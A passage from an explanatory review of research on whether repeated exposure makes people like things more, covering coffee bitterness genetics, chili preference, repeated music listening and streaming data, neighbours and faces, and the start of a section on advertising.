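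Human saliva may not dull bitterness. Melis, Aragoni and colleagues (2013), in *Marked Increase in PROP Taste Responsiveness Following Oral Supplementation*, found that giving people selected salivary proteins made PROP, a bitter compound used in taste research, taste stronger. Coffee drinkers also don't appear to become less sensitive to bitterness in general. If they did, they should find sprouts and cabbage easier to like, but Cornelis and van Dam found only weak correlations (below 0.15) between consumption of coffee or tea and consumption of bitter vegetables.

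### Genes for bitterness

Comparing the taste sensitivity of people who drink coffee and people who don't can't show which came first, because the habit may have altered their sense of taste. Ong, Hwang and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the role of bitter taste perception in coffee, tea and alcohol*, avoided this problem by using genetic variants, a method called Mendelian randomisation. Which variants a child inherits is largely a matter of chance, and drinking coffee can't change them afterwards. A link between a bitterness gene and coffee drinking is therefore better evidence than such a comparison that taste affects drinking.

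Ong and colleagues took one genetic variant each for the bitterness of caffeine, quinine and PROP. They knew from 1,757 young Australians how much each variant changed bitterness ratings, and they then checked how much coffee, tea and alcohol 438,870 British adults with different variants drank. Dividing the second effect by the first gives the effect of bitterness on drinking. Each copy of the caffeine variant, for example, raised bitterness ratings by 0.264 standard deviations and went with about 0.039 extra cups of coffee a day. So a whole standard deviation of extra bitterness goes with

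0.039 ÷ 0.264 ≈ 0.15 cups a day,

or about one extra cup a week. The average was 2.1 cups a day.

The other two variants had the expected effects on coffee drinking. People who tasted quinine as one standard deviation more bitter drank 0.08 fewer cups of coffee a day, and the same difference for PROP went with 0.02 fewer cups. People more sensitive to PROP also drank alcohol slightly less often, by about 0.14 occasions a month. The directions were reversed for tea, possibly because people who drink a lot of one drink less of the other. All of these effects are tiny, so inherited sensitivity to bitterness has little influence on who drinks coffee.

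Surprisingly, people who find caffeine more bitter drink more coffee. Ong and colleagues suggest that these drinkers learn to connect the taste with the stimulation that follows, and that a stronger taste would be a clearer signal. This is plausible, but the genetic variant accounted for only 2 per cent of the differences in how bitter caffeine tasted, and it could affect coffee drinking in some other way.

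Cornelis and van Dam followed this up in 2021 and found that people's taste preferences in coffee were more closely linked to genes that affect their response to caffeine than to genes that affect how they perceive bitterness. They had expected the bitterness genes to matter most for black coffee, because milk and sugar hide the taste. The pattern was similar for tea and dark chocolate. The researchers think these may be conditioned tastes, acquired because of caffeine's effects. This agrees with the breakfast experiments, which used a different kind of data.

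### Enjoying a harmless threat

Chili contains no caffeine, so people must come to enjoy it for another reason. Rozin and Schiller (1980), in *The nature and acquisition of a preference for chili pepper by humans*, interviewed and tested people in the United States and in Mexico, where they also watched families at meals. They concluded that eating gradually hotter food seemed to be enough to make people like chili. Among the Mexican 5- to 16-year-olds they tested, older children tended to tolerate more chili, with a correlation of 0.41.

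Rozin and Schiller also found that people who liked chili still felt it burn. When the researchers offered them crackers with more and more chili, many people's favourite was just below the level they found unpleasant or refused to try. This is unusual, because most foods become less pleasant only gradually as one adds more of an ingredient beyond the best amount.

Rozin later called his explanation benign masochism. The burn sets off the body's defences, such as sweating and watering eyes. The eater enjoys the body reacting as if it were in danger while knowing that it isn't, much as people do on a roller coaster. On this account, the initial dislike is necessary because the pleasure depends on that reaction. Repetition would matter mainly because it teaches people that the burn does no harm.

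In 2013 Rozin and colleagues tested the idea by asking 66 of the online adults whether their favourite level of chili burn was about the highest they could stand. Of those who answered, 43 per cent said it was, as did 67 per cent of those who liked the burn. Among those who liked thrill rides, 82 per cent said their favourite roller coaster was the scariest they could put up with. The figure was lowest for painful massage, at 29 per cent.

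These answers show that the pattern is common, but a third of people who like the burn did not report it. The wording may also have led people to agree. Benign masochism explains why nobody seems to enjoy nausea, which might really mean that something is wrong. It would also explain why animals so rarely come to like chili, if they can't recognize that the alarm is false. It is less convincing for coffee, because few people seem to drink espresso for the thrill, and Rozin and colleagues did not ask about the most bitter coffee people could stand.

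### Company, sugar and personality

Other people help with the first tastes, before any drug effect or pleasure in the burn can motivate someone to continue. In an interview in WGBH's *How do we grow to like the foods we once hated* (2015), Rozin attributed liking for chili largely to social pressure and teaching. Mexican families serve it at home, and a child who wants to seem grown up has a reason to keep trying. People who live where others eat chili also taste it more often, get more practice at judging the burn harmless and receive more approval, so researchers can't tell from surveys of different countries which of these matters most.

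Sugar and milk also help people start drinking coffee by making it less bitter. Sugar can even reduce the burn of chili. In *Sucrose alleviates capsaicin-induced tongue burning*, a rinse with 20 per cent sugar lowered people's pain ratings within a minute. Sweetness can also build a preference for the flavour that comes with it. In *Contexts Control Negative Contrast and Restrict the Expression of Flavor Preference Conditioning*, mice drank one flavour in very sweet water and another in slightly sweet water. When both flavours later came in slightly sweet water, the mice drank more of the one that used to be sweeter. People who start with sugary coffee could similarly carry some liking over to less sugary coffee, though the experiment had only eight mice.

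Calories may act differently from sweetness. *Postingestive reward acts through behavioral reinforcement and is conserved in obesity* tested flavour-nutrient learning in adults with flavoured yoghurts over six days and concluded that the reward from swallowed nutrients works by reinforcing behaviour. Adults might therefore eat more of a food because of its calories without liking it more.

Personality has a modest influence. Nadia Byrnes and John Hayes of Pennsylvania State University found that Americans who scored high on sensation seeking, a taste for new and intense experiences, liked chili more and ate more of it. *Spicy Personality* (Uçuk and Spence, 2026) notes that the link did not appear when Byrnes and Hayes used a behavioural test of risk-taking instead of a questionnaire. In the survey by Rozin and colleagues, the correlation between sensation seeking and liking for mouth burn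 was 0.22, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the differences in students' liking. *The Use of Demographics and Psychographics to Study Product Effects* mentions a small study of people who did and didn't eat spicy food, which found no relationship.

Genes also affect how much people like spicy food. Siebert and colleagues review a Finnish study of 331 twins in which genes explained between 18 and 58 per cent of the variation in this liking, depending on the measure. The rest came from the environment, which includes family meals, friends and how often people eat chili.

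### A weaker burn or a more enjoyable one

Someone who now enjoys a curry they once hated may feel less burn than they used to, which is a change in sensation, or may feel the same burn and have come to like it, which is a change in evaluation. To distinguish the two, an experimenter has to ask how strong the burn is as well as how much the person likes the curry, and then compare liking at the same felt strength.

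Someone whose mouth has only become less sensitive to chili can tolerate more of it but has no reason to add any, because they would still prefer no burn. People who like chili do add it. If the burn is roughly proportional to the dose, a cook can offset a 20 per cent loss of sensitivity by adding a quarter more chili, and people who do this want the sensation. Byrnes and Hayes, quoted in Popular Science's *Love Of Spicy Food Is Built Into Your Personality*, similarly describe "an affective shift towards a preference for oral burn" that people who dislike chili don't show.

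In another experiment that Siebert and colleagues summarise, Rozin and colleagues had 40 Americans rate the pleasure of eating crackers with different amounts of chili. For people who liked chili only slightly, only a weak burn improved the flavour. Stronger burns improved the flavour for people who liked chili more. The experiment compared different people, so it can't show that anyone's liking for the burn changed.

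Stevenson and Yeomans followed the same people over five servings of a meal and found that their growing liking for the burn did not depend on the burn feeling weaker. The volunteers also tasted tomato juice with increasing amounts of capsaicin before and after the series of meals. If the meals had made them less sensitive to capsaicin, the juice should have burned less the second time, but their ratings of the burn did not change. Their liking for the burn in the juice did not change either, so the liking they had developed for it in the meal did not carry over to the drink.

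## Why do people come to like music they have heard before?

People often come to like a piece of music after hearing it several times, even if they were busy with something else and barely noticed it. They are more likely to tire of it if they listen closely every time. Music is in one respect a simpler case than coffee or chili, because a melody has no caffeine or calories and causes no pain. Evaluative conditioning can still play a part, as when someone likes Pachelbel's Canon because they first heard it at a happy wedding.

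### Close listening and background listening

Szpunar, Schellenberg and Pliner (2004), in *Liking and Memory for Musical Stimuli as a Function of Exposure*, compared listening closely to music with hearing it in the background, in three experiments with 150 undergraduates. Each student heard six short pieces, some of them many more times than others. Some students had to listen closely to count the notes or name the main instrument. The others heard the music played quietly in their left ear while a recording of a Stephen King novel played in their right. These students pressed buttons whenever the narrator said "the" or "and", and counted how often he said "but".

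Afterwards everyone rated the six pieces and six new ones from 1 (dislike extremely) to 7 (like extremely). They then rated how sure they were that they had heard each piece before.

The first experiment used sequences of five to nine piano notes that fitted no Western scale and sounded mechanical. The second used 15-second excerpts from recordings of composers such as Bach, Mozart and Tchaikovsky. For the third, the researchers wanted something in between, so they played short note sequences on six different instruments.

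| Music | Times heard | Liking after close listening | Liking after background listening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piano notes | 4, 16 or 64 | No change | Small rise |
| Notes on six instruments | 4, 16 or 64 | Small rise, then a small fall | Larger rise |
| Orchestral recordings | 2, 8 or 32 | Clear rise up to 8 hearings, then a clear fall | Largest rise, still going at 32 |

In a session of about 40 minutes, students who listened closely to the orchestral excerpts gave their highest average rating, 4.65, to those they had heard eight times. After 32 hearings they liked an excerpt no more than one they had never heard.

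Szpunar and colleagues argue that the amount of exposure can't explain why liking fell most for the orchestral music, because students heard the note sequences up to twice as often. But the students spent more time listening to the orchestral music. Thirty-two hearings of a 15-second excerpt take eight minutes, while 64 hearings of a seven-note sequence take just over two. Real music may produce a larger rise and fall in liking because it is richer, or partly because the students heard more of it.

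### Liking and recognition can move apart

In the first experiment, liking for a tune did not rise with recognition. Among students who listened closely to the piano notes, confidence in having heard a sequence rose from 1.72 to 6.70 on the seven-point scale, while liking stayed flat. Background listeners liked the frequent sequences more but could not reliably tell them from new ones.

The results differed again for orchestral music, where two close hearings were enough to raise both recognition and liking. Liking then fell between eight and 32 hearings, when recognition was already close to its maximum. So liking can rise with or without recognition.

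Peretz, Gaudreau and Bonnel (1998), in *Exposure Effects on Music Preference and Recognition*, found a similar separation between liking and recognition for melodies. Hearing an unfamiliar melody again made people like it more. Changing the timbre, the quality of sound that distinguishes a flute from a piano, markedly affected recognition but had little effect on liking. The gain in recognition also lasted longer than the gain in liking. People might therefore come to like a tune they have heard before without recognising it, particularly if it is now played on another instrument.

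### Four weeks of daily listening

In *Repeated Listening Increases the Liking for Music Regardless of Its Complexity*, Madison and Schiölde (2017) studied listening in conditions closer to normal life than hearing the same 15 seconds of Haydn 32 times in one sitting. They gave 15 adults CDs with 40 unfamiliar instrumental excerpts, mostly pop, rock and jazz, to play once a day for about four weeks. The participants listened at home or in the car, usually while doing something else, and rated the excerpts at the first, tenth, nineteenth and twenty-eighth hearings.

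Madison and Schiölde also wanted to know whether complexity matters. A common theory holds that people like music best when it is neither too simple nor too complex for them. Since repetition makes a piece easier to follow, people should tire of simple music and come to like complex music as they hear it again. The researchers asked eight professional musicians to rate the complexity of 80 excerpts, and chose 40 at four distinct levels.

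Liking rose by about the same amount at every level of complexity and did not fall even after 28 hearings. The participants found the simpler excerpts duller, so the range of complexity was wide enough for them to notice. Four of the 15 participants showed a slight decline towards the end, almost always for simpler music, but none of the declines was statistically significant. The best predictor of liking was whether a person already listened to similar music, followed by the number of hearings and then complexity, which was a much weaker predictor than the other two.

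By the end, each person had heard every excerpt for between 18 and 35 minutes in total, far more than the eight minutes that were enough to spoil the orchestral excerpts in the laboratory. Spreading the hearings over a month or listening in the background may have prevented boredom. The two experiments differ in both respects, so it is unclear which mattered.

The result has other limits. The participants were keen enough on music to listen for 40 minutes a day, and the excerpts came from the researchers' own record collections. Participants heard all 40 excerpts equally often and had no new ones to rate for comparison at the end, so some of the rise in ratings could have come from people getting used to the style or rating more generously.

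### Learning what comes next

*Discovery Dynamics* (Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin, 2022) points out that some music fans play an album over and over before a concert so that they will enjoy it more. With films, people usually avoid learning the plot beforehand. Part of the difference may be that listeners take in music moment by moment and keep predicting how it will continue.

*Different theta connectivity patterns underlie pleasantness evoked by familiar and unfamiliar music* describes two kinds of knowledge that produce these predictions. Schematic expectations come from knowing a style. A person who has grown up with pop songs expects a chorus after the verse. Veridical expectations come from knowing a particular piece, as when a listener remembers that the drums drop out just before the last chorus. Each hearing adds to both kinds of knowledge, which makes the music seem less complex.

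The review *Atonal Music* suggests that people could come to enjoy even music that has no key and sounds chaotic at first, because after a few hearings they know what to expect at some points but are still pleasantly surprised at others. A commentary, *Predictions and the brain*, adds that surprises have little effect in an unfamiliar piece because the listener has no firm expectations.

Some evidence supports this last idea. *Psychological and neurobiological foundations of musical pleasure illuminated by new research*, from PsyPost, describes a study by Psyche Loui and colleagues that used melodies unfamiliar to both Chinese and American listeners. Unexpected notes affected liking more when listeners had heard the melody more often. The pattern was similar in both countries.

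Songs also repeat their own parts. A song with four choruses exposes the listener to the chorus four times per play, so the number of plays understates how often people have heard the catchiest part. Repetition may also help make sounds seem musical. In *Individual differences in musical melody perception moderate the speech-to-song illusion* (2026), Mandarin speakers rated spoken sentences as slightly more song-like after hearing them repeated, but did not rate how much they liked the sentences.

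### New songs on a streaming service

Streaming services record far more repeated listening than any laboratory could. In a 2022 study, Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin, who work for one such service, Deezer, followed 124 tracks from seven new albums for two months. They chose new releases because people were unlikely to know the songs already. The data covered 125,000 users who had each come across at least one of the tracks 40 times.

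Nobody asked these users what they liked. Sguerra and colleagues counted a song as listened to if the user let it run for at least 30 seconds, and treated anything shorter as a skip. They took the share of users who listened at each encounter as a measure of interest. This share rose over the first encounters and then slowly declined, an inverted U. It peaked at about the twelfth encounter, according to the curve they fitted:

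score = 0.7952 + 0.0048x − 0.0002x²,

where x is the number of the encounter. A standard statistical formula, the probit model, converts the score into a probability. The result is about 78.9 per cent at the second encounter, 79.5 per cent at the twelfth and 74.8 per cent at the fortieth. So the fitted rise is only about half a percentage point, much smaller than the fall that follows. The curve doesn't match the data exactly and may smooth over a steeper rise at the start, but most of these users were fans whose interest was high from the beginning.

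The researchers also found that interest in 30 classic rock albums, including *Nevermind* and *The Dark Side of the Moon*, only declined, as one would expect if people had got to know the songs years earlier. Users aged 21 or under were less likely than older ones to listen to the new songs at first, but their interest rose more and then fell faster. However, a 2017 meta-analysis that Sguerra and colleagues cite found the opposite of an inverted U for sounds.

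Sguerra, Hennequin and colleagues' larger study, *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability* (2025), used about 11 million encounters between 40,600 users and 12,500 tracks. Users' tendency to listen to a track again peaked after about ten plays. It also peaked about 24 hours after the previous play, probably because of daily habits.

### How Ex2Vec predicts the next play

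Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin (2023), in *Ex2Vec*, turned the inverted U into a model that predicts whether a person will listen to a song the next time it comes up. The model places every user and every song at a point in an abstract space. The distance between a user and a song represents how unfamiliar or complex the song is for that user. Each play brings the song closer, and it drifts back as the user forgets it:

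current distance = starting distance − λ × the sum, over all past plays, of 1/√(time since that play + c).

Here λ sets how strongly plays affect a particular user, and c is a constant that stops a very recent play from counting too much. The distance can't fall below zero. For example, if λ and c are both 1 and time is in days, a play three days ago reduces the distance by 1/√4, or 0.5. One from eight days ago reduces it by 0.33, and one from 24 days ago by 0.2. Together, the three plays bring a song from a distance of 5 to just under 4.

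A second equation converts distance into interest:

interest = α × distance + β × distance² + γ + b.

The values of α, β and γ come from fitting the model to the data, and b accounts for users who listen to almost everything and songs that almost everyone plays. When β is negative, interest is highest at an intermediate distance. If the best distance is 3, the song that started at 5 becomes more interesting with each play until its distance falls to 3, then less interesting. A song that started at 2 is already too familiar, so it becomes less interesting with every play, like the classic rock albums.

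Ex2Vec correctly predicted about 64 per cent of listens and skips, with the two weighted equally. Guessing would get 50 per cent, and a much simpler rule, that people will do whatever they did last time, got 60 per cent. Sguerra and colleagues suggest that a streaming service could use the model to stop recommending songs a listener is tired of. It could also keep recommending an unfamiliar song until the listener starts to like it, but this would work only if repetition causes the liking.

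### Why replays don't prove that exposure causes liking

In Szpunar's experiments, the researchers decided how often each student heard each piece, but people on Deezer can replay a song because they already like it. They may also hear it in a film, read that a friend loves it or want to learn the words before a concert. The 2022 data show when a song played and for how long, but not why, and a song can run past 30 seconds while nobody is listening.

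Interest can also appear to rise when nobody's liking has changed. For example, a group might contain 50 fans who let a song play 90 per cent of the time and 50 lukewarm listeners who do so half the time, with anyone who skips it leaving the group. The first time, 70 per cent let the song play. Fans then make up a growing share of those who remain, so the figure rises to 76 per cent the second time and 81 per cent the third. This could account for some of the rise in the 2025 study, where fewer people remained as the number of plays increased.

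The 2022 study avoided this problem by following the same people through all 40 encounters. But people who lost interest after five plays would usually not have reached 40, so the study mostly left them out. The 2023 data show how much this selection matters. When Sguerra and colleagues grouped listeners by how many times they eventually encountered a song, those with 5 to 16 encounters showed no initial rise, and only the groups with more encounters showed an inverted U.

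Choice and familiarity are just as hard to separate when people rate music directly. In *Functional Connectivity of Auditory, Motor, and Reward Networks* (2025), people rated music they had chosen themselves 3.97 out of 4 for liking and 3.86 for familiarity. Among pieces the researchers had chosen, listeners rated the supposedly new ones as more familiar than the well-known ones (2.72 against 2.34) but liked them less (1.90 against 2.77).

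A streaming service could test whether hearing a song makes people like it by adding the song to randomly chosen users' playlists and later asking all users how much they like it. Without such a test, the laboratory experiments are better evidence that exposure causes liking. The streaming data mainly show how interest changes among people who keep playing a song.

### How much of a culture's taste comes from exposure?

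Exposure may also shape tastes that a whole society shares. Western listeners find some combinations of notes pleasant, or consonant, and others unpleasant, or dissonant. Many scientists assumed this preference was innate. In *Indifference to dissonance in native Amazonians reveals cultural variation in music perception*, McDermott, Schultz and colleagues (2016) tested this assumption among the Tsimane', who farm and forage in the Bolivian Amazon. The first village they visited had no electricity or road, and Tsimane' music has no harmony.

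Researchers asked 64 Tsimane' villagers to rate the pleasantness of chords, along with people from a nearby town, the Bolivian capital and the United States. Americans strongly preferred consonant chords, especially American musicians. Residents of the Bolivian town and capital had a weaker preference, and the Tsimane' rated consonant and dissonant chords as equally pleasant. A second study with other Tsimane' participants gave the same result, even for harmonies made from recordings of Tsimane' songs.

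The Tsimane' preferred laughter to gasps, as the other groups did, so they had not simply misunderstood the task. They could also hear the difference in sound that underlies consonance. When asked whether they were hearing one sound or two, they did worse than Americans but much better than chance, and even the best performers did not prefer consonance.

Exposure doesn't explain every musical preference. The Tsimane' disliked roughness, the harsh beating of two notes very close in pitch, about as much as everyone else did. McDermott and colleagues therefore suggest that biology limits which differences between sounds people can hear, and culture largely determines which of those differences matter to them.

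This is good evidence against an innate preference for consonance, but weaker evidence for mere exposure. The groups also differed in language, schooling and wealth, and people in a Bolivian town hear Western harmony at dances and on television, which they may enjoy for other reasons. McPherson and colleagues (2025) note that Western listeners' preference for consonance grows from childhood to adulthood and with musical experience. Years of exposure would produce this pattern, but children also change in other ways as they grow up, and people who already enjoy harmony may be more likely to take up an instrument.

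## Does seeing people more often make us like them?

People tend to like someone a little more after seeing them repeatedly, even if the two never speak, although some experiments with faces have found no effect. In daily life, the effect of repeated exposure is hard to separate from everything else that happens when people keep meeting.

### Neighbours as friends and enemies

In *Social Pressures in Informal Groups* (1950), Leon Festinger, Stanley Schachter and Kurt Back studied housing for married students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They asked residents which three people in the development they saw most of socially. In one group of two-storey buildings, residents named about 41 per cent of their next-door neighbours but only about 10 per cent of the people at the far end of the same floor. Residents who lived near the mailboxes or at the foot of the stairs made more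 friends than those at the ends of the corridors.

Residents had little say in which apartment they got, so most had not moved in next to existing friends. But next-door neighbours do more than see each other. They can easily borrow a hammer or chat on the landing without planning to. These residents were also young married students with a lot in common, so their chats probably went well. The question was also about whom they saw, which isn't quite the same as whom they liked.

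In 2008 Mitja Back and colleagues reported an experiment in which new psychology students took randomly assigned seats at an introductory session. A year later, students were closer friends with those they had sat beside. Random assignment kept them from choosing their neighbours, but they could still talk to each other. One session adds very little exposure, so the seating may have mattered mainly by giving two people a reason to say hello the next time they met.

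*How Similarity and Spatial Proximity Shape Neighbour Relations within Residential Buildings* (2023) mapped relationships in four rented apartment buildings in Geneva. It measured distance by how easily neighbours could reach, see and hear each other, and found that nearby residents were more likely to interact regularly. The researchers also counted ties to familiar strangers, people residents recognise but don't really know. Surveys of friendship leave out these ties, where exposure without interaction is most common.

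Living close together also produces enemies. Ebbesen, Kjos and Konečni (1976) asked residents of a Californian condominium complex whom they liked and whom they disliked. Both groups tended to live nearby, and the disliked people lived even closer than the liked ones. Residents often disliked someone for spoiling their surroundings, for example with noise, and this affects close neighbours most. Mere exposure alone should produce friends, not enemies, so proximity seems instead to give people more chances to please or annoy each other.

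### Meeting without talking

Zajonc began his 1968 paper with a news story about a student at Oregon State University who had spent two months attending a speech class inside a big black bag, with only his bare feet showing. His classmates were hostile at first, then curious, and finally friendly. The story is poor evidence that seeing him repeatedly made them like him, because the class had plenty to discuss besides the sight of the bag.

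In 1973 Susan Saegert, Walter Swap and Zajonc arranged for strangers to meet repeatedly without talking. Women students moved between cubicles to taste drinks, supposedly for a study of taste. The timetable brought some pairs together as many as ten times and others less often or never. Some women tasted pleasant drinks and others unpleasant ones. Both groups gave higher liking ratings to the women they had met more often.

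The unpleasant drinks help test whether evaluative conditioning explains the whole effect. If it did, women who kept meeting over a nasty drink should have come to like each other less, but they didn't. They may have blamed the experimenter for the taste rather than each other, whereas a resident kept awake by a neighbour's dog knows the neighbour is responsible.

In 1992 Richard Moreland and Scott Beach reported a longer test in a lecture class of more than 100 students. Four women of similar age and appearance posed as students but did not interact with the rest of the class. One never attended, and the others attended 5, 10 and 15 times during the term. At the end of term, the class looked at pictures of all four. The more often a woman had attended, the more the students liked her and the more similar to themselves they thought she was.

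Textbooks disagree about whether students also found these women more familiar. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong reports that attendance did not affect recognition, while Lumen Learning's *Relationships* reports that women who attended more often seemed more familiar. Moreland and Beach themselves described the effect on familiarity as weak and the effect on liking as strong. As with the piano notes in Szpunar's experiment, students may have liked the women they saw more often without clearly remembering them.

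Moreland and Beach assigned each number of visits to only one woman, whereas Zajonc rotated his nonsense words across the numbers of exposures. If the woman who came 15 times also had the warmest smile, any liking caused by her smile would look like an effect of attendance. Choosing women who looked alike makes this less likely but can't rule it out.

### Seeing the same face again

People mostly see their own face reversed in a mirror, while their friends see it unreversed. In 1977 Mita, Dermer and Knight showed women a normal and a reversed print of their own photograph. The women tended to prefer the reversed print, and their friends tended to prefer the normal one. This can't be because one face was prettier, since both prints showed the same face.

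In *Exposure Effects in Person Perception*, Moreland and Zajonc (1982) controlled the number of exposures directly. Once a week for four weeks, they gave 128 University of Michigan students an envelope containing a photograph. Half the students saw the same young man every time, and the others saw a different man each week. The researchers used the same four photographs for both groups, so no single face could produce the result. Each week, students looked at the photograph for a few minutes, guessed how much the man would enjoy ten activities, and rated how much they might like him.

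Students who kept seeing the same man liked him more each week. Their ratings rose by about 1.2 points on a seven-point scale between the first week and the fourth, compared with about 0.1 in the other group (both figures calculated from the published trend scores). The difference between the groups is equivalent to a d of roughly 0.65, a little above the average in Bornstein's meta-analysis. But the students also guessed the man's hobbies, which takes effort, and Kirby's experiment with letters suggests that mental work on an item can increase liking by itself.

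The students had rated the activities for themselves beforehand, so Moreland and Zajonc could compare each student's guesses about the man with the student's own tastes. When the photograph stayed the same, the match grew closer over the four weeks. Students may have got bored and written down their own preferences, but the researchers saw no sign of boredom, and several students said they were happy to see a familiar face.

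Liking may have come first and led to the sense of similarity. The analysis suggested that perceived similarity would have risen only about half as much if liking had not changed, while liking would have risen almost as much if perceived similarity had not changed. But both changed over the same four weeks, so the analysis can't show which caused which.

In one experiment, 64 students saw ten men's faces ten times each and then read invented information about the tastes of four of the men. The men whose tastes matched a student's own seemed more familiar to that student, although every face had appeared equally often. Students' guesses about how often they had seen a face ranged from 0 to 40. So when people in a survey say they like familiar faces, some may be calling a face familiar because they like it.

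Besides the failed attempt that The Psychologist reported, another experiment with faces found no effect in its control group. *Prior brief meditation reduces distractor inhibition during cognitive interference* reports that this group rated neutral faces they had seen before at 4.27 and new ones at 4.30. People who had briefly meditated first preferred the faces they had seen, by 0.3 to 0.4 points. Zajonc's definition of exposure doesn't require any special state of mind, so the control group's result counts against a dependable effect with faces.

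### Does knowing more about someone make us like them less?

Getting to know someone, unlike seeing the same photograph of them again, adds facts about them. In *Less is more*, Norton, Frost and Ariely (2007) argued that extra facts usually reduce liking. Ariely (2008) explained in *Ideas that helped make 2007 what it was* that people fill the gaps in what they know optimistically, assuming that a stranger is like them and enjoys the same things. More information undermines that assumption. Norton and colleagues added that once people notice one difference, they are more likely to interpret whatever they learn next as another difference.

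In one experiment, 76 people on or around the MIT campus read a list of four, six, eight or ten traits and rated how much they would like a person who had them. The traits were picked at random from 28 that included "bright", "polite", "boring" and "stubborn". People who read longer lists gave somewhat lower ratings, with a correlation of −0.23 between list length and liking. In another study, users of a dating site who had already been on a date said they knew more about the other person, but liked them less, than users whose date was still to come.

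Reis, Maniaci and colleagues (2011), in *Familiarity Does Indeed Promote Attraction in Live Interaction*, objected that people don't get to know each other from random lists of traits. In conversation, people look for things they have in common and explain themselves. Hearing how shy someone felt at their first campus party is different from reading the word "introverted". The dating study's sample was also a problem, because all the participants came from the dating site, and people whose date had gone well had less reason to return there.

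Reis and colleagues then ran two experiments in which strangers of the same sex talked to each other. In the first, pairs of students asked each other questions, such as what they would change about high school. Some pairs had two questions and talked for about two minutes, while others had six and talked for about six and a half. Pairs with six questions scored 4.17 on a seven-point measure of attraction, against 3.55 for pairs with two. The difference was large (d = 0.91), but the experiment had only 25 pairs, and the measure combined liking with closeness and perceived similarity.

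In the second experiment, 110 pairs of students chatted online one, two, four, six or eight times, with the number assigned at random. Each chat lasted about 10 to 15 minutes, and the students could talk about anything but did not see each other. Average attraction and interest in further contact both increased with the number of chats.

| Number of chats | Pairs in which someone wanted further contact | Pairs in which someone tried to make contact within two weeks |
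|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.6% | 11.1% |
| 2 | 41.2% | 15.0% |
| 4 | 52.4% | 25.0% |
| 6 | 51.6% | 26.7% |
| 8 | 62.5% | 31.3% |

The groups were small. The eight-chat group had only 16 pairs, so 31.3 per cent means five pairs. The students also had to keep chatting to meet the study's requirements, whereas in ordinary life many would have stopped after one dull conversation. This requirement makes the experiment a better test of whether contact causes liking, though less informative about what usually happens after two strangers meet.

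Students who chatted more often felt more comfortable and thought their partner understood and responded to them better, and these feelings statistically accounted for the rise in attraction. The result is therefore also not evidence for mere exposure, since a photograph or a silent woman in a lecture hall offers neither that comfort nor that responsiveness.

Ariely, Frost and Norton (2011), in *Does familiarity breed contempt or liking?*, accepted that familiarity can lead to liking in certain cases. Reis, Maniaci and colleagues (2011) replied in *In Live Interaction, Does Familiarity Promote Attraction or Contempt?*, rejecting their specific objections but agreeing that the field needed a theory to explain both sets of results. The two sides later proposed one together in *When Does Familiarity Promote Versus Undermine Interpersonal Attraction?* (Finkel, Norton and colleagues, 2015), in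 which the effect of familiarity depends on the stage of a relationship, from first becoming aware of someone, through surface contact, to a mutual relationship.

Meanwhile, the original finding with trait lists looked weaker after Ullrich and colleagues used the same materials in 2013 and found no drop in liking. Norton, Frost and Ariely (2013), in *Less is often more, but not always*, replied by citing a large body of data from outside the laboratory. The replication had also changed some details, such as the wording of the instructions, so it didn't settle the matter.

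Horsham, Haydock-Symonds and colleagues (2025), in *Does learning more about others impact liking them?*, ran a much larger test with 801 American students. It was a registered report, meaning reviewers approved the methods before the researchers collected data. As in the original research, about 80 per cent of the students expected to like a person more if they knew more about them. But when the same students rated people described by four, six, eight or ten traits, the correlation between the number of traits and liking was close to zero. Students did like people with four traits more than people with eight, but no other comparison between list lengths showed a difference.

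The sample was large enough to give a 95 per cent chance of detecting a correlation about half the size of the original. Longer lists did not reduce liking, and they did not make people seem less similar to the reader, which was the proposed reason for the drop.

Horsham and colleagues also showed traits one at a time. When the first trait didn't describe the student reading it, the student came to like the person more by the fifth trait, and then liking levelled off. The researchers suggest that learning more can overcome a poor first impression. A simpler explanation is that the traits were random, so after a first one that didn't fit the student, the next few would usually fit better.

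There is now little evidence that reading more of a person's traits makes people like that person less, and longer lists did not make people like them more either, as people expect. Neither result is strong evidence about conversation. Horsham and colleagues did not repeat the dating studies, so people may still like each other less after a first date than before it, because they have learned more that could disappoint them.

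### Faces of another race and contact between groups

Seeing some members of a group can affect how much a person likes other members they have never seen. In *Mere Exposure and Racial Prejudice* (2008), Leslie Zebrowitz and colleagues showed a series of Asian faces in quick succession to White participants, who then liked a different set of Asian faces more. The same happened in a second experiment with Black faces, which participants saw too briefly to notice. Zebrowitz and colleagues suggest that some prejudice comes from reacting negatively to faces unlike the ones a person is used to. If so, seeing more varied faces could reduce prejudice slightly, though liking photographs of a group's members more doesn't necessarily lead to treating them fairly.

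Seeing mostly one's own group may make people more negative towards other groups. *Subliminal exposure to faces and racial attitudes* (2007) describes experiments in which White participants became more negative towards Black people after being shown White faces subliminally. Their attitudes towards White people did not become more positive, although the mere exposure effect predicts that they would. In the last experiment, only participants who already held strong attitudes towards White people became more negative towards Black people.

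Contact between groups involves much more than exposure. The idea that contact reduces prejudice became influential in the 1950s through Gordon Allport, who argued that it works best when people meet as equals, cooperate towards a common goal and have the support of the authorities. None of these conditions concerns how often people see each other. Contact that allows close friendships to form also seems especially effective. Reis and colleagues note that researchers at first assumed any contact would help, but later found that it can make matters worse where it feeds existing dislike and suspicion. *Positive intergroup contact modulates fusiform gyrus activity to black and white faces* also cites research in which negative contact increased prejudice.

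Surveys usually can't separate the effect of seeing people from the effect of getting on with them. *Racism is not about “race”* reports that people in China and Britain who interacted more often with members of another ethnicity were more willing to do things such as drink from the same bottle as a stranger of that ethnicity. The correlations were 0.27 in China and 0.20 in Britain. Repeated exposure may have put people at ease, but so may pleasant conversations, and people who were already at ease may have sought out more contact.

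## Does repeating an advertisement make people prefer the brand?

In laboratory studies, repeating an advertisement often makes people like it more, at least for the first few showings. The effect on what people buy is much weaker. For most established brands, extra television advertising raises sales too little to cover its cost.

Wear-in is the phase in which repeating an ad makes it work better. Wear-out is the later phase, in which another showing adds nothing or does harm. When wear-out begins depends on whether researchers measure recall, attitude, choice or sales. Someone who has heard the same jingle 30 times may remember the brand perfectly and be sick of it. In a shop, that person may still pick the brand because no other comes to mind, or leave it on the shelf because a rival costs less. Sales figures include purchases by people who never saw the ad, and they also change with prices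 and seasons.

### Repeated arguments

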